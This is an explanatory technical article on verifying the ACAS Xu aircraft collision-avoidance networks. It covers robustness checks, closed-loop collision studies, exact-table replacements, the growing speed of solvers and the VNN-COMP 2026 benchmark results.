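Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input can change the advisory. A network is δ-locally robust at a point x if it gives the same advisory for every input that differs from x by at most δ in each coordinate. They checked this for one network at five arbitrary points, using five values of δ from 0.01 to 0.1.

Three points were robust at every δ. The other two were robust up to 0.025 but had counterexamples at 0.05 and above, so 19 of the 25 checks were UNSAT and six were SAT. The solving time rose steeply with δ. For one point, it went from 6 seconds at 0.01 to 14,560 seconds at 0.1. A SAT answer is not necessarily a fault, because any network that gives more than one advisory must switch between them somewhere. Katz and colleagues note that the acceptable δ has to be set separately for each point.

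Global robustness requires that, for any two inputs within δ of each other, each score differs by at most ε, whereas local robustness compares inputs only with a fixed point x. The query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs to 600 for an ACAS Xu network. The inputs can also lie anywhere in the domain, so most of the ReLU phases can't be fixed in advance, as they can when the inputs are confined to a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

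### From single advisories to whole flights

An open-loop property can hold without offering any protection. For two aircraft at the same altitude, property 3 applies when they are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they meet in under a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship less than 25 feet sideways. A near mid-air collision means a horizontal separation of less than 500 feet and a vertical separation of less than 100 feet, so the turn comes far too late to prevent one. Property 5 concerns aircraft at the same altitude and 250 to 400 feet apart, which already counts as a near mid-air collision. These properties are useful checks for gross errors, but safety depends on the advice the ownship received earlier.

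Closed-loop verification covers the whole flight, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and the new positions become the next input. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed ten closed-loop test cases, which involve only five of the 45 networks. Both aircraft are at the same altitude, their speeds are constant, and the intruder flies straight. The ownship starts anywhere in a box that extends 5,000 feet to either side of a given point and 200 feet ahead of and behind it.

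The study used two tools, NNV and nnenum, to compute all the positions the ownship could reach. When a set of positions could lead to several advisories, the tools followed each advisory separately. Both tools proved the ownship safe in all ten cases. On average, nnenum took 172 seconds and NNV took 39 hours. The proofs cover only ten starting boxes with fixed speeds and headings.

Bak and Tran tried to cover all of it by allowing every ownship speed from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, every intruder speed up to 1,200, and all relative headings. Their other assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an ownship that follows each advisory exactly and immediately.

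Their method works backwards from collisions. It rounds the positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they enter the network, so checking a grid cell takes only one run of the network. They divided all possible collision states into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, they computed where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and kept the cells in which the network would have given the required advisory. They then repeated this step. If the resulting chain of cells reached a distance of more than 60,760 feet between the aircraft, where the system is not yet active, it described a complete flight that ends in a collision.

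This search found collisions within a minute, and they also occurred when Bak and Tran replayed the flights on the original networks without rounding. In one case, a slow ownship turned as soon as a fast intruder came within range but did not get away in time. In a more worrying case, the ownship was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it, and the advisories turned it back into that path. In a third, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the bearing input jumped from −π to π, a jump that Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

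The proof for ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second took 32 minutes. It applies only to the version with rounded inputs, not to the original networks, though rounding could be made a permanent part of the system.

The collisions are rare. Bak and Tran also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 collisions per batch. The ownship flew no faster than 452 feet per second in any of the simulated collisions, but the backward search found a collision with the ownship at 882 feet per second. Because Bak and Tran tested only the networks, their study does not establish whether the fault lies in the compression or in the original table. But it refutes the claim that the networks are safe under all their intended operating conditions.

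Sheikhi and Bak (2023), in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, defined eight benchmarks of increasing breadth and ran a million simulations of each. In the broadest, which varies the speeds, the distance and the intruder's position and heading, 0.0008% of flights at the same altitude ended in a collision, or 8 in a million. Bak and Tran's rate was close to this, at about 11 in a million. The captions give the unit as collisions per million, but most entries would then be fractions of a collision, so the figures are read here as percentages. When the intruder turned at a constant rate instead of flying straight, the collision rate rose to between 0.04% and 0.06%. Sheikhi and Bak judged full verification of this benchmark to be beyond the tools of the time. Because collisions exist, a complete tool would have to return a counterexample, and safety could be proved only for narrower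 conditions or a changed system.

### Matching the table exactly

Engineers can avoid compression errors by keeping the table entries wherever a network is wrong. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Damour and colleagues (2021) did this for part of ACAS Xu. They divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used verification tools to check whether the network agreed with the table throughout each box. They ran a fast approximate method first, then used Reluplex and another solver, Planet, on the boxes it left undecided. If the tools could not confirm agreement, the system stored the table entries for that box and used them instead of the network. The study covered only aircraft at the same altitude, each flying at one fixed speed.

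Christensen and colleagues built an open-source version for HCAS, a simplified system modelled on early ACAS Xu prototypes. Its 40 networks gave the right advisory on 99.65% of the grid states, and the networks and stored exceptions take up 4.76 MiB in total. Their check is weaker than Damour and colleagues' because it compares single grid points rather than whole boxes, so in flight the system must round each input to the nearest grid point. HCAS also fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu standard would need about 1.2 billion states per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS, and they warn that their sizes do not predict those of a production system.

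Boniol and colleagues replace the networks with binary decision diagrams. Each diagram is a graph, built from one table, that reads the input one bit at a time and ends at an advisory. When two branches lead to identical decisions, the diagram stores them only once, which works well because neighbouring states usually have the same advisory. The five tables shrink from 944 MB each to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB, and every grid state keeps its exact advisory. On a desktop computer, a lookup took 0.45 microseconds on average, compared with 1.6 microseconds for the networks.

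Verification also becomes simpler. A property is represented as another diagram, and it holds if the diagram of its violations shares no state with the system's diagram. This even allows conditions that compare two inputs, such as the intruder being slower than the ownship.

The main drawback of the diagrams is that they store only the winning advisory. ACAS Xu handles several intruders by combining the scores for each one, so the present diagrams work for only one intruder. Their exact agreement with the table rules out compression errors, but like the networks with stored exceptions, they also reproduce any mistakes in the table. Whether the table's advice prevents collisions has to be checked separately, in a closed-loop analysis.

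## How ACAS Xu became a standard benchmark

Researchers have tested verifiers on the 45 ACAS Xu networks since 2017. Queries that once took hours or days now take seconds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu queries. Researchers can therefore no longer use the set to rank the best verifiers, but they can still use it to catch wrong answers and compare results with older work.

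### Why researchers adopted it

A good verification benchmark has public networks, properties with real-world meaning, cases where those properties hold and cases where they fail, a range of difficulty, and published solving times for comparison. *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for CAISAR, a platform that passes queries to several verifiers, attributes the popularity of ACAS Xu to its low dimension (five inputs) and well-defined semantics. Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020) chose it for *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* because many earlier papers had used it and some of the tools from those papers were public. They also mention its mix of safe and unsafe cases and its original solving times, which ranged from seconds to days, with some queries left unsolved.

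ACAS Xu probably also became a standard benchmark because Katz and colleagues published the networks in a repository, so other groups could run the same queries. The solving times they gave for each property probably helped too, and later papers measured their speed-ups against Reluplex.

Some of the properties have a clearer purpose than others. Property 3, which covers head-on encounters, has an obvious one. Property 1 is stranger because it limits the absolute score for "clear of conflict", while the advisory, as Bak and colleagues point out, depends only on how the five scores compare.

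### Faster solvers after 2017

*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) introduced ReluVal, which uses intervals instead of the simplex method. For a box of inputs, it computes an interval for each output that is certain to contain all of that output's possible values. If the intervals are too wide to decide the query, it cuts the box in half and checks each half separately.

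| Property | Reluplex (seconds) | ReluVal (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 443,560 | 14,603 |
| 2 | 123,420 | 117,243 |
| 3 | 35,040 | 19,019 |
| 4 | 13,920 | 442 |
| 5 | 23,213 | 217 |
| 6 | 220,331 | 47 |
| 7 | over 86,400 | 9,240 |
| 8 | 43,200 | 40 |
| 9 | 116,442 | 15,640 |
| 10 | 23,683 | 11 |

Wang and colleagues report a 200-fold average speed-up. A few very large ratios, such as 4,729 for property 6, raise that average considerably. The total time for these ten properties fell by a factor of about six, and the factor would have been somewhat larger if Reluplex had finished properties 1 and 7. ReluVal also ran on many cores (8 according to the abstract, 16 according to the description of the set-up), which may account for part of the gain.

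Times from different papers are hard to compare, and a speed-up means little unless the same people ran both tools on the same machine. *NNV*, a 2020 paper on the tool of that name, reports tests of several verifiers on all 45 networks, using four cores. On property 3, Reluplex took 28,454 seconds, its successor Marabou 19,466, NNV's exact method 1,371 and ReluVal 416. Wang and colleagues had reported 19,019 seconds for ReluVal on the same property with three fewer networks.

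Bak and colleagues instead made exact enumeration fast. Their program, nnenum, passes the whole set of inputs through the network one ReLU at a time. If a ReLU's input can be either positive or negative, the program splits the set in two where that input is zero. Each piece that reaches the output corresponds to one combination of ReLU phases, and the program checks whether it overlaps the violating region. For property 9, there were 338,600 pieces.

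They tested each improvement on 180 queries, covering properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes per query. Breadth-first search solved about 90 queries, and switching to depth-first search raised that to about 120, mainly because it reached violations sooner. They then added zonotopes, simple shapes that enclose the exact set. If the whole zonotope lies on one side of zero, the ReLU's phase is fixed and the tool can skip solving a linear program. This raised the count to about 145. With further refinements and 12 threads, the tool solved all 180 queries within the limit on a six-core laptop.

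No method was fastest in every case. Neurify, the successor to ReluVal, was fastest on property 1, where the outputs stay so far from a violation that rough bounds are enough. On properties 2 to 4, nnenum was generally faster for queries that took more than about two seconds.

### Why splitting the inputs works

Interval methods lose precision because they treat related quantities as independent. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes 2x − x for x between 0 and 1. The true output is x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 2] and gets [−1, 2], which is too wide by 2. Cutting the input range in half gives [−0.5, 1] and [0, 1.5], which together cover [−0.5, 1.5] and are too wide by only 1. Wang and colleagues prove that cutting each input into N parts reduces the excess at least in proportion to 1/N.

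ReluVal also carries formulas forward where it can. In the example, it keeps 2x and −x as expressions and adds them to get exactly x. It has to drop part of a formula when a ReLU's phase is uncertain. Smaller boxes help here too, because fewer ReLUs can change phase inside them, and the bounds are exact once every phase is fixed.

The computation needed for input splitting depends on the number of inputs. Splitting each of five inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, which a computer can check in parallel. For a 784-pixel image, the same division gives 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. ReluVal reduces the work by first splitting the input with the most influence on the output. If an output only rises or only falls as an input increases, ReluVal checks just the two ends of that input's range. The computation still depends on the number of inputs despite these savings, so a tool can do very well on ACAS Xu with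 a method that fails on images. PyRAT, one of the three tools with a perfect score in 2026, splits inputs on small networks and ReLU phases on larger ones.

### The competition set

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run every verifier on cloud machines of equal cost. Its ACAS Xu benchmark tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and properties 5 to 10 on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Katz and colleagues ran 171, leaving out nine of the queries for property 2 and three each for properties 3 and 4. The time limits for all the queries in a benchmark can add up to at most six hours, so each ACAS Xu query gets 116 seconds.

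A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets none for a timeout. The scores on each benchmark are then scaled so that the best tool gets 100, which makes every benchmark count equally, however many queries it has.

The set contains 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT queries, but the SAT queries, in which the property is false, lack variety. Property 2 accounts for 39 of them, and Katz and colleagues had judged its failures acceptable. Another six come from testing properties 3 and 4 on the three networks that the 2017 study left out. The last two come from properties 7 and 8.

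The 2026 results also correct the 2017 tally for property 2. Katz and colleagues reported that the property failed on 35 of the original 36 networks and held on one, but it fails on 34 and holds on two. Wang and colleagues had dropped two networks from property 2, saying that rounding had led Reluplex to report false counterexamples and that neither network had a real one. They were right about the network for a previous strong left and 1 second until loss of vertical separation, for which the competition result is UNSAT. Several tools found a counterexample for the other network, which covers a previous strong right and 5 seconds.

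### The 2026 results

| Tool | UNSAT | SAT | Solved, out of 186 | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 183 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 | 1 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 179 | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 178 | 3 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 157 | 0 |
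| n2v | 80 | 38 | 118 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 92 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 85 | 46 |

Marabou did not enter the competition. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, computes linear bounds on a graphics processor and splits the problem where the bounds are too loose. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second overall and received no penalties in the main track.

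PyRAT proved property 1 in under three seconds on every network, not counting start-up time. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours on the networks where it finished. Reluplex could not decide property 7, but α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Property 2 was among the slowest queries on the network for a previous advisory of weak right and 5 seconds until loss of vertical separation, taking α,β-CROWN 12.9 seconds and nnenum 67. These tools ran on much more powerful machines than Bak and colleagues' laptop, so better algorithms explain only part of the change since 2020.

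SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property with one set of bounds and no splitting. It solved 49.5% of the ACAS Xu queries. All 54 of its proofs were for properties 3 and 4, which have small input regions, and it did not prove property 1 for any of the 45 networks. ACAS Xu is therefore still too hard for the simplest methods, unlike the competition's malware-detection benchmark, where SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 queries.

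The penalties show that an easy benchmark can still be useful for finding errors in verifiers. ACT received all three of its penalties on properties 5, 9 and 10, which hold. Agate's developer attributes its poor result to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples.

The competition checks counterexamples but does not require proofs of UNSAT answers, so an unsound tool can score points for them. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, then answers UNSAT if the range it has found contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this is unsound, because the search may miss the true extreme. It still earned full points for 115 UNSAT answers on ACAS Xu, all of them correct. Ladner and colleagues name requiring proofs as a longer-term goal. Another benchmark in the competition partly addresses this problem by using networks for which the correct answers are known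 in advance. These networks are built from 3-SAT formulas, much like those in the 2017 NP-hardness proof.

### Counterexamples within numerical tolerance

A counterexample very close to the boundary can be valid on one computer and invalid on another. For example, if the scores for clear of conflict and weak left are almost equal, two programs that add the same numbers in a different order may produce different results for which score is lower.

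Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by up to a small fixed tolerance. A query can be UNSAT as written but SAT once its constraints are loosened, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct under the rules.

In 2026, the organisers required each counterexample's input to meet its limits exactly and ran it through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks. If the output meets its constraints exactly, the counterexample counts as correct and any tool that answered UNSAT counts as wrong. If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its 10 points, but the counterexample cannot be used to penalise other tools. The rule makes borderline decisions reproducible, but they may still be mathematically wrong because ONNX Runtime also rounds.

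### Is the benchmark exhausted?

There is a strong case against using ACAS Xu to measure progress at the frontier. Three tools have perfect scores on it and mostly finish well within the time limit. Each network has about 13,000 parameters and five inputs, whereas the largest network in the competition, the image classifier VGGNet16, has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs.

A fixed public benchmark also encourages developers to tune their verifiers to it. Bak and colleagues found that the verifier ERAN came with a hard-coded strategy for property 9, which first divided the inputs into 6,300 regions. ERAN's run time did not include the time spent finding that number.

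However, network size alone is a poor measure of difficulty, because the size of the input region and the number of undecided ReLUs also matter. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries on VGGNet16, some of which allow only a single pixel to change. On a benchmark of much smaller image classifiers, chosen partly because earlier attempts had timed out, it solved 38 of 60.

Researchers also use ACAS Xu to measure more than the number of solved queries. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark and compares how tightly different methods bound the outputs under property 1. CORA's bounds were by far the widest, although it solved 184 queries in the competition, where it can split the problem repeatedly. The paper also verifies properties 1, 3 and 4 on every network they apply to.

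New variants make the old networks harder to verify. One, ReluSplitter, uses ACAS Xu as one of four sources and rewrites each network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose phase is uncertain. Two other variants, with 50 queries each, appeared in the competition's extended track in 2026. Ladner and colleagues do not describe them, but the variants' names suggest that one compares pairs of networks and the other tests monotonicity, meaning whether an output moves in only one direction as an input increases. Both use a new version of the competition's query language that can refer to several networks, or to the same network more than once.

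The comparison variant separates the leading tools better than the original set. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 queries, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. The monotonicity variant is less informative. All 50 of its queries are SAT, so it does not test whether a tool can prove that a property holds, and four of the five tools that scored found every counterexample.

### Two versions of the networks

Two versions of the networks are in circulation, one that takes inputs in feet, radians and feet per second and one that takes normalised values, so anyone who reuses them should check the units. In CAISAR's normalised version of property 3, a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet becomes roughly −0.304 to −0.299, and an ownship speed of at least 980 feet per second becomes at least 0.3. If someone combines the limits from one version with a network from the other, the verifier may return a result that is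 correct but covers a different range of inputs from the one intended.

Outputs must also be compared in the same units. To show how easy property 1 is, Bak and colleagues note that one network's clear-of-conflict score always stays below 1, while the threshold is 1,500. But CAISAR's normalised threshold is about 3.99. If the score of 1 is also normalised, the margin is much smaller than their comparison suggests.
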